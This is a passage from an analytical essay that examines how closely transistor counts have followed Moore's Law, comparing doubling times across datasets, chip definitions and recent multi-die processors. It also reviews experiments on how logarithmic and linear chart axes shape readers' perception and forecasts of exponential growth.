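The data leave a little room for Kurzweil's reading. Tuomi points out that the last chip on Moore's 1975 chart, a CCD, stored 16,384 bits. Moore plotted it at about 32,000 components and did his calculations as if it had 64,000. If the true figure was about 16,000, counts had doubled every 14 months since 1959, and yearly doubling was a slight exaggeration. Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, also found a doubling time of 14 months for the early period. But an error of two months is too small to explain the change in doubling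 time from one year to two.

The Computer History Museum's *1965* adds that Moore's newer data included more microprocessors, which were less dense than memory chips. Tuomi illustrates the gap with the Intel 8080, a processor with 4,500 transistors that he dates to 1975. A chart that follows memory chips until 1975 and processors afterwards could show a slowdown even if transistor counts for both kept growing at the same rate as before.

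Moore had also switched from counting components on the chip where they were cheapest to counting them on the most complex chip on the market. The Chip Letter quotes him attributing the popular 18-month version of his law, which appears in neither paper, to David House, an Intel colleague. House combined the two-year doubling with faster transistors to predict computer performance.

### A straight line since 1971

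Our World in Data's *Moore's law* (2026) takes its counts from a dataset by the computational scientist Karl Rupp. The series covers microprocessors from 1971 to 2021 and keeps only the highest count for each year. Our World in Data's *Moore's law has accurately predicted the progress in transistor counts* gives values of 2,308 transistors for 1971 and 58.2 billion for 2021, a doubling every 2.03 years. It calls these values averages, which is inconsistent with keeping only each year's maximum.

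This is evidence for steady exponential growth, and Our World in Data presents it that way. However, the series matches Moore's 1975 forecast. Had yearly doubling continued from 65,000 components in 1975, the leading chip of 2021 would have had almost 5 quintillion, about 80 million times the actual number. The series starts in 1971, so it leaves out most of the period of yearly doubling. Adding the 1960s would make the line bend downwards.

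The first and last values give only an average. Published counts for prominent processors allow a rough check by decade. The table below uses processors on a single die, or piece of silicon, and compares two sets of boundary years:

| Decade | Doubling time, boundaries at 1971, 1980, 1990 … 2020 | Doubling time, boundaries at 1971, 1981, 1991 … 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 1.8 years | 2.0 years |
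| 1980s | 2.4 years | 2.3 years |
| 1990s | 1.9 years | 1.4 years |
| 2000s | 1.7 years | 2.7 years |
| 2010s | 2.7 years | 2.2 years |

The fastest decade differs between the two columns, mainly because the chip for 2000 is Intel's Pentium 4, with 42 million transistors, and the chip for 2001 is Fujitsu's SPARC64 V, with 191 million. Moving the boundary by one year therefore moves more than two doublings from one decade to the other. In both columns, doubling times vary around two years rather than shrinking from decade to decade, as they would in a double exponential.

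### All Intel processors, or only the best

Tuomi disputed even the claim of steady exponential growth. He plotted every Intel microprocessor in the company's reference guide, up to the Pentium III and Celeron, and fitted a separate trend to each of three periods. Transistor counts doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the arrival of the 386 family, and every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families.

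Kurzweil, who reported an R² of 0.987 for an exponential fitted to Intel's chips, replied that such a chart should include only the best chip of each date. This rule is reasonable for measuring what manufacturers can achieve, because companies keep selling simpler, cheaper chips alongside their best ones, and including those flattens the trend even if the technology has not slowed.

Applying Kurzweil's rule to Intel's main designs gives these doubling times:

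| Period | Processors at start and end | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1971–1985 | 4004, 386 | 24 months |
| 1985–1989 | 386, 486 | 23 months |
| 1989–1993 | 486, Pentium | 34 months |
| 1993–1997 | Pentium, Pentium II | 38 months |
| 1997–2000 | Pentium II, Pentium 4 | 14 months |

The rule makes the slowdown milder and later but doesn't remove it. For eight years, the transistor counts of Intel's best designs doubled only about every three years. Growth then recovered rapidly, which brought the average doubling time for 1971 to 2000 back to about two years.

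Part of the recovery came from cache, fast memory that holds the data a processor is using. Intel had been putting some cache on separate chips beside the processor, but moved it onto the processor die in the late 1990s. Tuomi cites the 300 MHz Celeron of June 1998, which had 7.5 million transistors. A version released a couple of months later had 19 million, with the extra transistors used for memory. That increase is 1.3 doublings, or more than two and a half years of progress at the usual rate.

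Moving cache from a separate chip onto the processor makes the processor faster, but it also raises the transistor count without a matching improvement in manufacturing. Memory cells pack more tightly than the rest of a processor, so counts rise faster as the share of cache increases.

Brenner (2001) noticed in *More on Moore's Law* that a *Physics Today* chart of Intel chips did not match its caption. The chart's line doubled every 26 months, but the caption gave a fourfold increase every three years, which is a doubling every 18 months. Over 30 years, the caption's rate would produce about 70 times as much growth as the line's.

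Brenner thought growth had slowed in steps, with doubling times of 12 months at first, 18 months from the mid-1970s and nearly two years in the 1990s. He expected further slowing and cited an industry roadmap that projected a 24-fold increase in transistors per processor from 1999 to 2009. Actual growth was faster. Tuomi puts Intel's Pentium III Xeon of 1999 at about 28 million transistors, and the company's six-core Xeon of 2008 had 1.9 billion, a 68-fold increase in nine years.

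### How dates can straighten a line

Plotting a chip also requires choosing a date, and Tuomi shows that the options can be years apart. The 16-kilobit DRAM chip belongs in 1976 if the chart uses the year it became available, but in 1983 if it uses the year when shipments suggest it was cheapest to make. At a two-year doubling time, transistor counts grow 11-fold in those seven years.

The semiconductor industry's roadmap separates four stages in a chip's life: demonstration, market introduction, volume production and lowest cost. Manufacturers demonstrated the 1-gigabit DRAM in 1997 and introduced it in 1999. In 2002, the industry expected volume production in 2003. Tuomi says most charts of Moore's Law don't specify which date they use.

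A hypothetical example shows how mixing the stages can hide a slowdown:

| Transistors | Year of introduction | Year on the chart | Stage used for the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 1 | Volume production |
| 4,000 | 3 | 4 | Volume production |
| 16,000 | 7 | 7 | Introduction |
| 64,000 | 12 | 10 | Demonstration |

When the chips are dated by year of introduction, the doubling time lengthens from 1.5 years to 2 and then 2.5. The chart places them three years apart, so the doubling time stays at 1.5 years. This difference can arise without anyone intending it, because old chips enter the records when they are already common, while new ones make the news as soon as a company shows them.

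Tuomi's own discussion has a similar problem. He describes an increase from 275,000 transistors on the 386 in 1988 to 1.4 million on a version of the 486 at the end of 1992, a doubling about every two years. But Intel introduced the 386 in 1985, and counting from that date, the doubling time is about three years.

The choice of chips gives a chart-maker still more freedom. Tuomi notes that in a chart Moore published in 1979, most Intel chips from 1977 and 1978 fell between one and three orders of magnitude below the line for maximum complexity. Choosing freely among them could produce almost any slope over a short period. Our World in Data's rule of taking the highest count each year removes most of this freedom, but it leaves open what counts as one chip.

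### Count and density

Our World in Data's article describes its chart as showing transistor density, but the chart shows the number of transistors per chip. Density is the number per unit of area. The three quantities are related by

count = density × area,

so the growth rate of the count is the sum of the other two growth rates. A manufacturer can raise the count by making transistors smaller, by making the chip bigger, or both.

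Burg and Ausubel measured all three for leading chips from Fairchild and Intel between 1959 and 2013:

| Measure | Earlier doubling time | Later doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 14 months | 25 months |
| Transistors per unit of area | 17 months | 33 months |
| Chip area | 8.3 years over the whole period | 8.3 years over the whole period |

The break between the two periods comes in the early 1970s. Growth then slowed, as the doubling times for both transistor count and density nearly doubled. After the break, the count grew noticeably faster than density because chips also got bigger.

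A comparison over half a century gives a similar split. Intel's 4004 of 1971 had 2,250 transistors on 12 square millimetres, and Apple's M1 Max of 2021 had 57 billion on 420 square millimetres. Between the two, the transistor count doubled every 2.0 years on average, density every 2.6 years and area every 9.8 years. About a fifth of the doublings in transistor count came from larger chips and the rest from higher density.

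### S-curves within the trend

Burg and Ausubel then tested whether density had grown exponentially. They took the densest product of each year and first fitted two exponentials, with a change of rate in the early 1970s. This fit was systematically poor, with every point from 1999 onwards above the line. Two successive S-curves fitted better, scoring −40 against −26 for the exponentials on a measure much like Nagy and colleagues' BIC (lower is better).

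On closer inspection, they found six shorter waves. In each, density rose at least tenfold within about six years and then hardly changed for at least three. The waves are compatible with fairly steady exponential growth over the long run, because a tenfold gain every nine years averages out to a doubling every 2.7 years. A growth rate measured only during a rise or only during a pause would be far from that average.

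The number of waves is less certain than their existence. The search procedure looked for a steep rise followed by a plateau, so it was likely to find one. Chipmakers also introduce new manufacturing processes at intervals, which makes a yearly record move in steps. The later data come from Intel alone, so some pauses may have been specific to Intel.

Kurzweil's theory also relies on successive S-curves, but requires each to be steeper than the last. Burg and Ausubel's two main curves, centred on 1979 and 2008, each took 9.5 years to go from 10% to 90% of its rise, so within integrated circuits, at least, the second was no quicker than the first.

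The second curve levels off at 10 million transistors per square millimetre. The M1 Max had about 136 million in 2021, so density passed this apparent ceiling in the next wave of growth. Burg and Ausubel had written that the industry might overcome future limits.

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis thinks the whole sequence must end in an S-curve too. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, starts from the logistic equation, in which the speed of growth depends both on the level already reached and on the room left below a ceiling M:

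X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀))).

Here t₀ is the midpoint and α sets the steepness. Long before the midpoint, the S-curve is almost the same as the exponential M·e^(α(t − t₀)). The exponential is 15% higher than the S-curve when the S-curve has reached 13% of its ceiling. Modis takes this as the point at which people can tell the two curves apart, and the quantity still has to grow about sevenfold to reach its ceiling.

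The calculation shows why a long exponential record is no evidence against a future ceiling. But while the data still look exponential, it can't locate the ceiling, because it gives only a minimum for the remaining growth, which is sevenfold. For transistor counts, Modis therefore relied on Moore's expectation of three more generations. Three full doublings would multiply the count by eight, but Modis expected less because growth would slow on the way. He fitted a curve that reached its ceiling by the late 2020s.

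Later chips exceeded that limit. The newest processor Modis mentions, Intel's Poulson, had 3.1 billion transistors, and eight times that is about 25 billion. Amazon's Graviton2 had 30 billion on one die in 2019, and the M1 Max had nearly twice as many two years later. But Modis was writing about Intel microprocessors, and Intel has stayed closer to his curve. Its Sapphire Rapids server processor of 2023 had at most 48 billion transistors across four dies, or about 12 billion on each.

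### More researchers for the same growth

A growth rate can stay constant while the effort needed to sustain it rises greatly. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling chip density every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. The growth rate sustained per researcher had therefore fallen by a factor of about 18.

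This is hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's explanation for acceleration. In his main model, the growth rate is proportional to the resources that people put into computing. If researchers are the resource, 18 times as many should have cut a two-year doubling time to about six weeks. Instead, the doubling time stayed near two years or lengthened. Some of those researchers were presumably working on lower power use or cheaper production, which density doesn't measure, but that work probably doesn't account for most of an 18-fold increase.

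Other costs have also risen exponentially. Tuomi recounts that in 1979 Moore estimated the cost of designing a chip was doubling every two years. The Chip Letter cites Rock's law, named after the Intel investor Arthur Rock, under which the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. It also gives a reported price of $275 million for one new lithography machine, which prints circuits onto silicon.

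Progress in chips may still be self-reinforcing. The Chip Letter describes a cycle in which better chips create a bigger market, which pays for the research and factories that produce better chips. On Bloom and colleagues' figures, this cycle has kept growth going without speeding it up. It also depends on growing sales. If research budgets stopped rising while each doubling kept getting harder, doublings would take longer.

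Planning may be another reason the line is so straight. The Chip Letter argues that Moore's Law became partly self-fulfilling because it gave chipmakers and their suppliers a common timetable. A firm that wanted to move faster had to wait for equipment that others were developing to the same schedule. Tuomi rejects the idea that the law drove the industry and gives more weight to unusual economic conditions. In either case, steady growth came from rising effort, so the record gives little reason to expect regular doublings without that effort.

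### What counts as one chip in 2026

NVIDIA reports 336 billion transistors for Rubin, a GPU for data centres. This is close to Our World in Data's trend, which reaches about 320 billion in 2026 when extended from 58.2 billion in 2021 with a doubling every 2.03 years.

But Rubin is a different kind of processor from those in that series. It also consists of two main dies joined in one package, rather than a single chip, and each die is about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure. NVIDIA's Vera is a closer comparison because it is a central processor. Its 227 billion transistors, also spread over several dies, imply a doubling every 2.5 years since 2021.

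Packages with several dies date back to at least 1993, when IBM's POWER2 combined eight chips with 23 million transistors in total. Intel's Pentium had 3.1 million at the time. The dataset behind Our World in Data's chart includes such packages too. Rupp's *42 Years of Microprocessor Trend Data* gives the record at the time as 19 billion transistors, for AMD's Epyc, which has four dies with 4.8 billion each. Counting Epyc's dies together hardly affected the trend in 2017, because Qualcomm's Centriq had 18 billion on one die.

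The distinction between transistors per package and per die matters more now that dies have reached their maximum size. NVIDIA's P100 of 2016 had 15 billion transistors on a single die, while Rubin has half of its transistors on each of two dies. Between the two GPUs, the count doubled every 2.2 years per package and every 2.9 years per die. Starting a year earlier, with a GPU that had 8 billion transistors, would shorten the doubling times to 2.0 and 2.5 years.

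Rubin's predecessor, Blackwell, had 208 billion transistors, according to Tech Briefs' *CES 2026* (2026). Like Rubin, it used two dies near the maximum size, so the 62% increase since 2024 must have come almost entirely from density, which grew at a rate equivalent to doubling every 2.9 years. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026) puts each Rubin die at around 800 square millimetres, or about 210 million transistors per square millimetre.

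Other definitions of a chip give very different records. PCIM's *Final transistor count update of 2025* (2025) lists 184 billion for Apple's M3 Ultra and 4 trillion for the WSE-3, a Cerebras processor that takes up a whole silicon wafer. Its 2020 predecessor had 2.6 trillion. A wafer-sized chip can't get any bigger on the same wafer, and the growth between these two models implies a doubling time of more than six years.

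NVIDIA has also advertised a Vera Rubin board with six trillion transistors. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's new six trillion transistor Vera Rubin superchip for AI* assumes that this total includes all the memory and supporting chips. A chart that plotted Blackwell's 208 billion transistors for 2024 and the whole board's six trillion for 2026 would show a doubling every five months.

PC Gamer also mentions a planned Rubin Ultra package with four GPU dies, which would roughly double the transistor count again even if the transistors were no smaller or cheaper. Moore's standard in 1965 was the cost of each component, so an extra die counts as progress by that standard only if it makes the transistors cheaper.

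## How a logarithmic axis changes what readers see

On a logarithmic axis, the line for transistor counts since 1971 looks nearly straight, although the doubling time varied between about 1.4 and 2.7 years from decade to decade. A log axis can make uneven growth look steady because it shrinks short departures from a trend, and many people misread it. But over long periods a linear axis distorts the record more. In chart-reading experiments, the better axis depends on the task.

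### How much a log axis compresses

On a chart 15 centimetres tall that covers 15 orders of magnitude, roughly the range of Kurzweil's chart of 49 machines, each order of magnitude gets one centimetre. A tenfold error in a machine's rating moves its point by one centimetre, and a twofold error moves it by three millimetres.

Interruptions look just as small. Suppose a quantity doubles every two years, stops growing for five years and then resumes at its old rate. It misses 2.5 doublings, a factor of 5.7, so the rest of the line runs less than eight millimetres below where it would have been. Many readers would mistake the five-year halt for a minor fluctuation.

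Recent changes in the datasets would also be hard to see on a logarithmic axis. On a chart of memory per dollar since 1957, a fivefold price rise takes up about 6% of the height. On a chart of Kurzweil's formula from 1900 onward, the 80-fold gap between his forecast for 2023 and his own data point takes up 9%.

A lasting change in the growth rate is easier to see, because its effect accumulates. If the slope triples over the record, the line bends by the same amount whether the chart covers three orders of magnitude or 15. But the steeper the line already is, the less it turns with each further halving of the doubling time. On a square chart that covers 100 years and 15 orders of magnitude, the angles are:

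| Doubling time | Angle of the line |
|---|---|
| 4 years | 27° |
| 2 years | 45° |
| 1 year | 63° |
| 6 months | 76° |

### A high R² does not show a straight line

People who describe a trend as exponential often cite a high R², which compares the scatter around the fitted line with the total variation in the data. When a quantity has grown by many orders of magnitude, the total variation is so large that even a badly fitting line has a high R².

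Let x run from 0 at the start of a record to 1 at the end, and suppose the slope on the log axis rises evenly to three times its initial value. Then log y is proportional to x + x², because the slope of that curve is 1 + 2x. For evenly spaced data, the variance of x + x² is 61/180, and the best straight line leaves a variance of 1/180. Therefore

R² = 1 − (1/180)/(61/180) ≈ 0.984.

If a quantity grew by 15 orders of magnitude in 75 years while its doubling time shrank from three years to one, a straight line fitted to it on a logarithmic axis would imply a doubling time of 1.5 years throughout. The line would be too low by a factor of about 18 at both ends and too high by a factor of about four in the middle.

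R² is also 0.984 for a slowdown of the same size, where the slope falls linearly to a third of its initial value and log y is proportional to 3x − x². Even a growth rate that starts at zero and rises linearly gives an R² of 0.94.

Kurzweil's exponential fit to the transistor counts of Intel's chips had an R² of 0.987. Perfectly smooth data would produce the same R² if the slope rose 2.6-fold or fell to less than 40% of its initial value. That R² rules out linear growth, but it is poor evidence that the doubling time held steady.

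Nordhaus's published growth rates show the same problem. When the growth they imply from 1945 to 2006 is plotted on a log axis, a straight line fits it with an R² of about 0.98, even though growth slowed for a long period in the middle.

R² also rises with the range of the data, so a longer record can have a higher R² than a shorter one even if every machine's rating is just as unreliable. If the true trend is straight and the points scatter around it with a standard deviation of a factor of ten, R² would be about 0.43 over three orders of magnitude and 0.95 over 15.

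### The moving knee on a linear axis

Switching to a linear axis does not solve these problems, because the apparent knee moves with the end of the chart. For example, a quantity might start at 1 in 1960 and double every two years. If one person charts it in 2000 and another in 2020, each with a linear axis just tall enough for the latest value, the knee will appear later on the second chart.

| Year | Value | Height on the chart ending in 2000 | Height on the chart ending in 2020 |
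|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 1,024 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 1990 | 32,768 | 3% | 0.003% |
| 1994 | 131,072 | 13% | 0.01% |
| 2000 | 1.05 million | 100% | 0.1% |
| 2010 | 33.6 million | – | 3% |
| 2014 | 134 million | – | 13% |
| 2020 | 1.07 billion | – | 100% |

Growth seems to take off in the mid-1990s on the earlier chart, but on the later one that decade looks flat and the take-off seems to come in the mid-2010s. With a two-year doubling time, the curve always reaches a tenth of its final height 6.6 years before the chart ends.

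A linear axis also hides a slump that happened long enough ago. If this quantity had stopped growing from 1970 to 1980, neither linear chart would show it. On a log axis, both charts would show a flat stretch for that decade, and the chart ending in 2000 would match the earlier part of the one ending in 2020.

This flattening affects forecasts too. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment from April 2020 in which 122 volunteers saw the first 20 days of hypothetical virus outbreaks and estimated the number of cases on day 30. The vertical axis ran either to 1,000, which suited the data, or to 10,000, as it would if the chart also had to fit a more advanced outbreak. People underestimated growth most on linear charts that ran to 10,000, where the early curve looked almost flat. On log charts, the range of the axis made no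 difference.

Volunteers also made better forecasts with the log axis than with the linear one at the two slowest growth rates, which averaged 31% and 34% a day. At faster rates, the log axis's advantage was mainly over the linear chart that ran to 10,000. The researchers had explained log axes to the volunteers beforehand, so the results may overstate how well people read such a chart without help.

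### Extending exponential growth by eye

People underestimate exponential growth even without a misleading chart. In 1975, Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to extend a series that grew by a factor of e (about 2.7) each year. The correct value for the tenth year was e¹⁰, or about 22,000, but 90% of the participants gave less than half of that.

Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) reported in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* that people extended exponential series at a constant growth rate, but typically used less than a fifth of the true exponent. Someone who made this error with a quantity that doubles every two years would extend it as if it took more than ten years to double.

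Adding data points did not help, as the title of that paper states. This is a little surprising, because people generally extrapolate better from graphs with more points, according to the review *The Pictorial–Semantic–Task Framework for Understanding Graph Comprehension* (2026). In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar (1977) found that people made much smaller errors with falling series than with rising ones. When the falling series was shown as numbers, about a quarter of people extended it correctly. People may therefore find a falling price per gigabyte easier to extend than a rising number of gigabytes per dollar, although both describe the same trend.

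A log axis might also help by turning the curve into a straight line, which is easier to extend. *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022) tested how well 521 people could extend scatterplots, either by pointing or by giving a number. They extended linear trends accurately but underestimated noisy exponential ones. The errors looked as if people sometimes mistook an exponential for a quadratic curve. A log axis reduced the bias, as did noise-free data and knowledge of mathematics. Historical data on computing are very noisy, so a linear chart of them has both the noise and the linear axis that made forecasts worse.

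### Misreading values on a log axis

These benefits depend on readers understanding the axis. The economist Irving Fisher promoted log charts in 1917, writing, "When one is once accustomed to it, it never misleads." Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) quote him and disagree in *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19*.

Scientists misread log charts too. In *Logarithmic scales in ecological data presentation may cause misinterpretation* (2018), Menge, MacPherson and colleagues found at least one log axis in 22% of the papers that the journal *Ecology* published in 2015. They also surveyed nearly 1,000 ecologists and found widespread misconceptions. On a chart with two log axes, most respondents misjudged which of two animal populations changed more steeply with distance, although most got it right on linear axes. Menge reports in *Eschew logarithmic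 obfuscation!*, his account of the project, that respondents' confidence was unrelated to their understanding. He also says that a referee who misread the log axes in an earlier version of the paper helped get it rejected.

The survey used charts with log scales on both axes, which are harder to interpret than the usual charts of computing, where time is on a linear axis. But in experiments with pandemic charts, readers were similarly confused when only the vertical axis was logarithmic. In *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* (2020), Romano and colleagues showed 2,074 US residents the total number of COVID-19 deaths in the country, on either a linear or a log axis. When asked which of two successive weeks had the larger increase, 84% of those shown the linear chart answered correctly, compared with 41% of those shown the log chart.

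That is worse than guessing between two answers, so the log axis probably misled many people rather than just confusing them. On a log chart, a line can flatten while the absolute gains keep growing, so anyone who compares the heights of two rises will pick the wrong week. The difference was even larger with data for an imaginary infection, where the published regression implies that about 92% of people were right with the linear axis and 10% with the log axis.

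Both questions were about absolute gains, which a linear axis shows directly. A reader of Romano and colleagues' summary objected that people might do better with a log axis if asked whether the rate of transmission had slowed. Romano and colleagues replied that they couldn't rule this out. The objection matters for charts of computing because the dispute there is about growth rates.

In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023) tested 95 students in Vilnius on several tasks. The charts showed hypothetical daily COVID-19 cases in Spain, Finland and the Czech Republic, and the Czech outbreak followed the Spanish one after a delay.

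| Task | Correct with linear axis | Correct with log axis |
|---|---|---|
| Read the number of cases on one day | 86% | 42% |
| Say when cases increased more | 95% | 42% |
| Say how the gap between two countries changed | 93% | 54% |
| Predict which country's path a third would follow | 60% | 96% |

Many students made the most basic mistake in the first task, where a point lay halfway between the marks for 100 and 1,000 on a log axis. They chose 500, but the point's value was about 300. The same mistake on a chart of computing would turn 3 million operations per second into 5 million. That error is less than one doubling, so it matters little over a century but can distort a comparison of two nearby years.

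Computer science students did no better than language students at first. A short lesson reduced students' difficulties with both axes, and those with more mathematical training benefited most. The researchers designed the tasks to expose the weaknesses they expected in each axis, so the large differences don't show how often readers make mistakes in everyday use.

### Why the pandemic studies disagree

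The experiments conflict most over forecasts. Hutzler and colleagues and Ciccione and colleagues found that a log axis improved them, but Romano and colleagues found that it made them worse. In the Romano study, people who saw the linear chart predicted an average of 63,429 total US deaths a week ahead, while those who saw the log chart predicted 71,250. The actual number was 54,256.

The explanation may lie partly in how the data changed after the period shown. A log axis tends to raise people's forecasts, which helps those who would otherwise forecast too little growth. In Romano and colleagues' experiment, both groups overestimated on average, so the higher forecasts were worse. The final question in Melnik-Leroy and colleagues' experiment fits this explanation, because students underestimated future cases with the linear axis and overestimated them with the log axis.

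This doesn't account for every result. In *Graphs with logarithmic axes distort lay judgments*, Ryan and Evers (2021) showed 266 people real case counts and another 403 people a hypothetical outbreak that followed an exponential formula. Most forecasts in both groups were too low, but the log axis made the average error larger. It also made overestimates more common with the real data and less common with the hypothetical data, so it didn't push forecasts consistently in one direction.

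The evidence for larger errors is also weaker than it first appears. Ryan and Evers found no significant effect with the statistical tests they had planned. A significant effect appeared only after they limited the influence of extreme answers more strictly and analysed each person's forecasts together. They give sensible reasons, but a result that depends on a choice made after seeing the data needs confirmation. Their third experiment, with 891 people, provides some confirmation, because the log axis increased errors for all four countries they asked about.

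In that experiment, people who saw log charts were also less likely to expect growth rates to rise, and they saw the virus as less dangerous. *Logarithmic Axis Graphs Distort Lay Judgment*, a preprint, reports that education reduced such effects but did not eliminate them. But being less likely to expect a rise isn't necessarily a mistake, because a linear chart of steady exponential growth gets steeper every year, and a reader can easily conclude that the growth rate is rising when it is constant.

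It is less clear whether the axis also changes people's opinions. In *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support*, Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues (2020) showed 2,500 Canadians a linear chart, a log chart or no chart. The three groups supported confinement about equally and expected it to last about as long. The researchers suggest that people had already made up their minds or had already seen many such charts. Romano and colleagues reported differences in support for closing businesses, but only after adjusting for other answers, such as how worried people were. A direct comparison of their two groups found no significant difference, so their results are closer to the Canadian ones than their summary suggests.

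### Spotting a bend

*Perception and Cognitive Implications of Logarithmic Scales for Exponentially Increasing Data* (Robinson, Howard and VanderPlas, 2024) reports the experiment most relevant to acceleration. Participants looked at sets of 20 small scatterplots and tried to find the one with a different shape. In each set, 19 plots came from the same rising curve, and one came from a curve that bent more or less sharply. All the curves started and ended at about the same values, so participants had to judge the bend.

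The analysis covered 311 people and 3,958 sets of 20 plots. People picked the odd plot 65% of the time on log axes and 47% on linear axes, compared with 5% for random guessing. But they did better with the linear axis when the odd plot was moderately curved and the other 19 were almost straight. On the log axis, those 19 became clearly curved and the odd one almost straight. Robinson and colleagues conclude that people struggle to find a line among curves, though they can easily find a curve among lines.

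This favours log axes for the historical data, because a reader looking for acceleration has to tell a curve from a straight line on a log axis, but one curve from another on a linear axis. The participants' task was easier than reading a single chart of computing, though, because they could compare each plot with 19 others.

### Plotting the doubling time

Showing the data on both linear and logarithmic axes avoids some of these problems. Romano and colleagues recommend a linear axis for the general public, or at least both versions, and Our World in Data lets readers switch its transistor chart between the two. Neither axis shows the doubling time directly, but a chart-maker can plot it instead, or plot the gaps between the data and a fitted straight line (the residuals).

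| Growth | Doubling time against date | Residuals on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Flat | Scatter around zero |
| Double exponential | Falls, but more and more slowly | U shape |
| Hyperbolic | Straight line down to zero | U shape, steepest at the end |
| One jump in the growth rate | Drops from one level to another | V shape |
| Gradual slowdown | Rises | Arch |

With good data, a chart of doubling times can also separate the two accelerating curves. On a log axis, the doubling time of a double exponential falls in a straight line, while that of a hyperbola falls ever more steeply.

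Doubling times also seem to be easier to understand than growth rates. In Schonger and Sele's *Intuition and exponential growth* (2021), people predicted the spread of a disease after learning either that cases grew by 26% a day or that they doubled every three days, which is almost the same rate. The correct answer was about a million in both groups, but the median answer was 15,000 among people given the growth rate and 256,000 among those given the doubling time. A better description of exponential growth may help more than a warning that people underestimate it. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (2020), more than 80% of the people asked about case numbers expected others to underestimate exponential growth, yet participants made the same mistake themselves.

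The main difficulty with plotting doubling times is noise. Suppose the true doubling time is two years, and the first and last machines in each period have independent errors of about a factor of two. Typical errors would then produce estimates between 1.3 and 4.6 years for a five-year period, and between 1.7 and 2.3 years for a 20-year period. But a long period can hide a slump by averaging over it. A useful chart would therefore show error bars and more than one period length.

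Doubling times also make small changes look dramatic when growth is close to zero. A fall in growth from 3% a year to 1%, for example, lengthens the doubling time from 23 years to 70. If the quantity shrinks, as memory per dollar did in 2025 and 2026, it has no doubling time. The growth rate is better to plot for such periods because it can be zero or negative.

Residuals don't require the chart-maker to choose periods. The table below applies the idea to Nordhaus's published growth rates, using a straight line between the 1945 and 2006 values instead of a fitted one:

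| Year | Height on a log chart | Height of the straight line | Gap in doublings | Computing per dollar, compared with the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 0% | 0% | 0 | Equal |
| 1955 | 16% | 16% | −0.3 | 82% |
| 1965 | 31% | 33% | −0.9 | 53% |
| 1975 | 43% | 49% | −2.5 | 18% |
| 1985 | 51% | 66% | −6.1 | 1.4% |
| 1995 | 77% | 82% | −2.2 | 21% |
| 2006 | 100% | 100% | 0 | Equal |

The 1985 value is below the line by a factor of about 70, which takes up 15% of the log chart's height. A chart of only the gaps between the data and the line would use its whole height for the same difference, so the slump and recovery would stand out. A steadily rising growth rate would have produced a smoother and more symmetrical dip.

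Residuals can mislead too, because chance alone can produce a U shape or an arch. A statistical test like the one Nagy and colleagues used is a better guide to whether such a pattern is real.
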